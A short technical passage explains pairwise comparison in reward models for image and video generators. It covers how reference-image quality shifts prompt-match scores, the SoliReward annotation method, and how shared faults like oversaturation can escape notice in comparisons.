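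Comparing pairs avoids some of the difficulty of giving one picture an absolute score. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, adding a reference image raised the prompt-match score from 71.6 to 73.0 for FLUX and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Seedream. However, the results depend on the quality of the reference. The score was 83.6 when the reference was chosen from the best two of 16 pictures and 80.6 when it was chosen from the worst two. A poor reference probably gives a weaker training signal because almost any picture beats it. Two pictures of different quality might beat it with probabilities of 98% and 99%, so their rewards would differ by only 0.01.

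Pairwise labels can also be noisy because annotators disagree about which of two videos is better. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes SoliReward, a method that has annotators judge each video separately, then builds training pairs from videos with different prompts. This reduces disagreement but requires all annotators to apply the same standard of quality.

A comparison can also fail to reveal a fault that both pictures share. If the references come from a generator whose colours have already become too strong, another oversaturated picture won't look unusual beside them. Including some pictures from the original generator among the references could help the reward model detect the drift, unless it gives higher scores to stronger colours.
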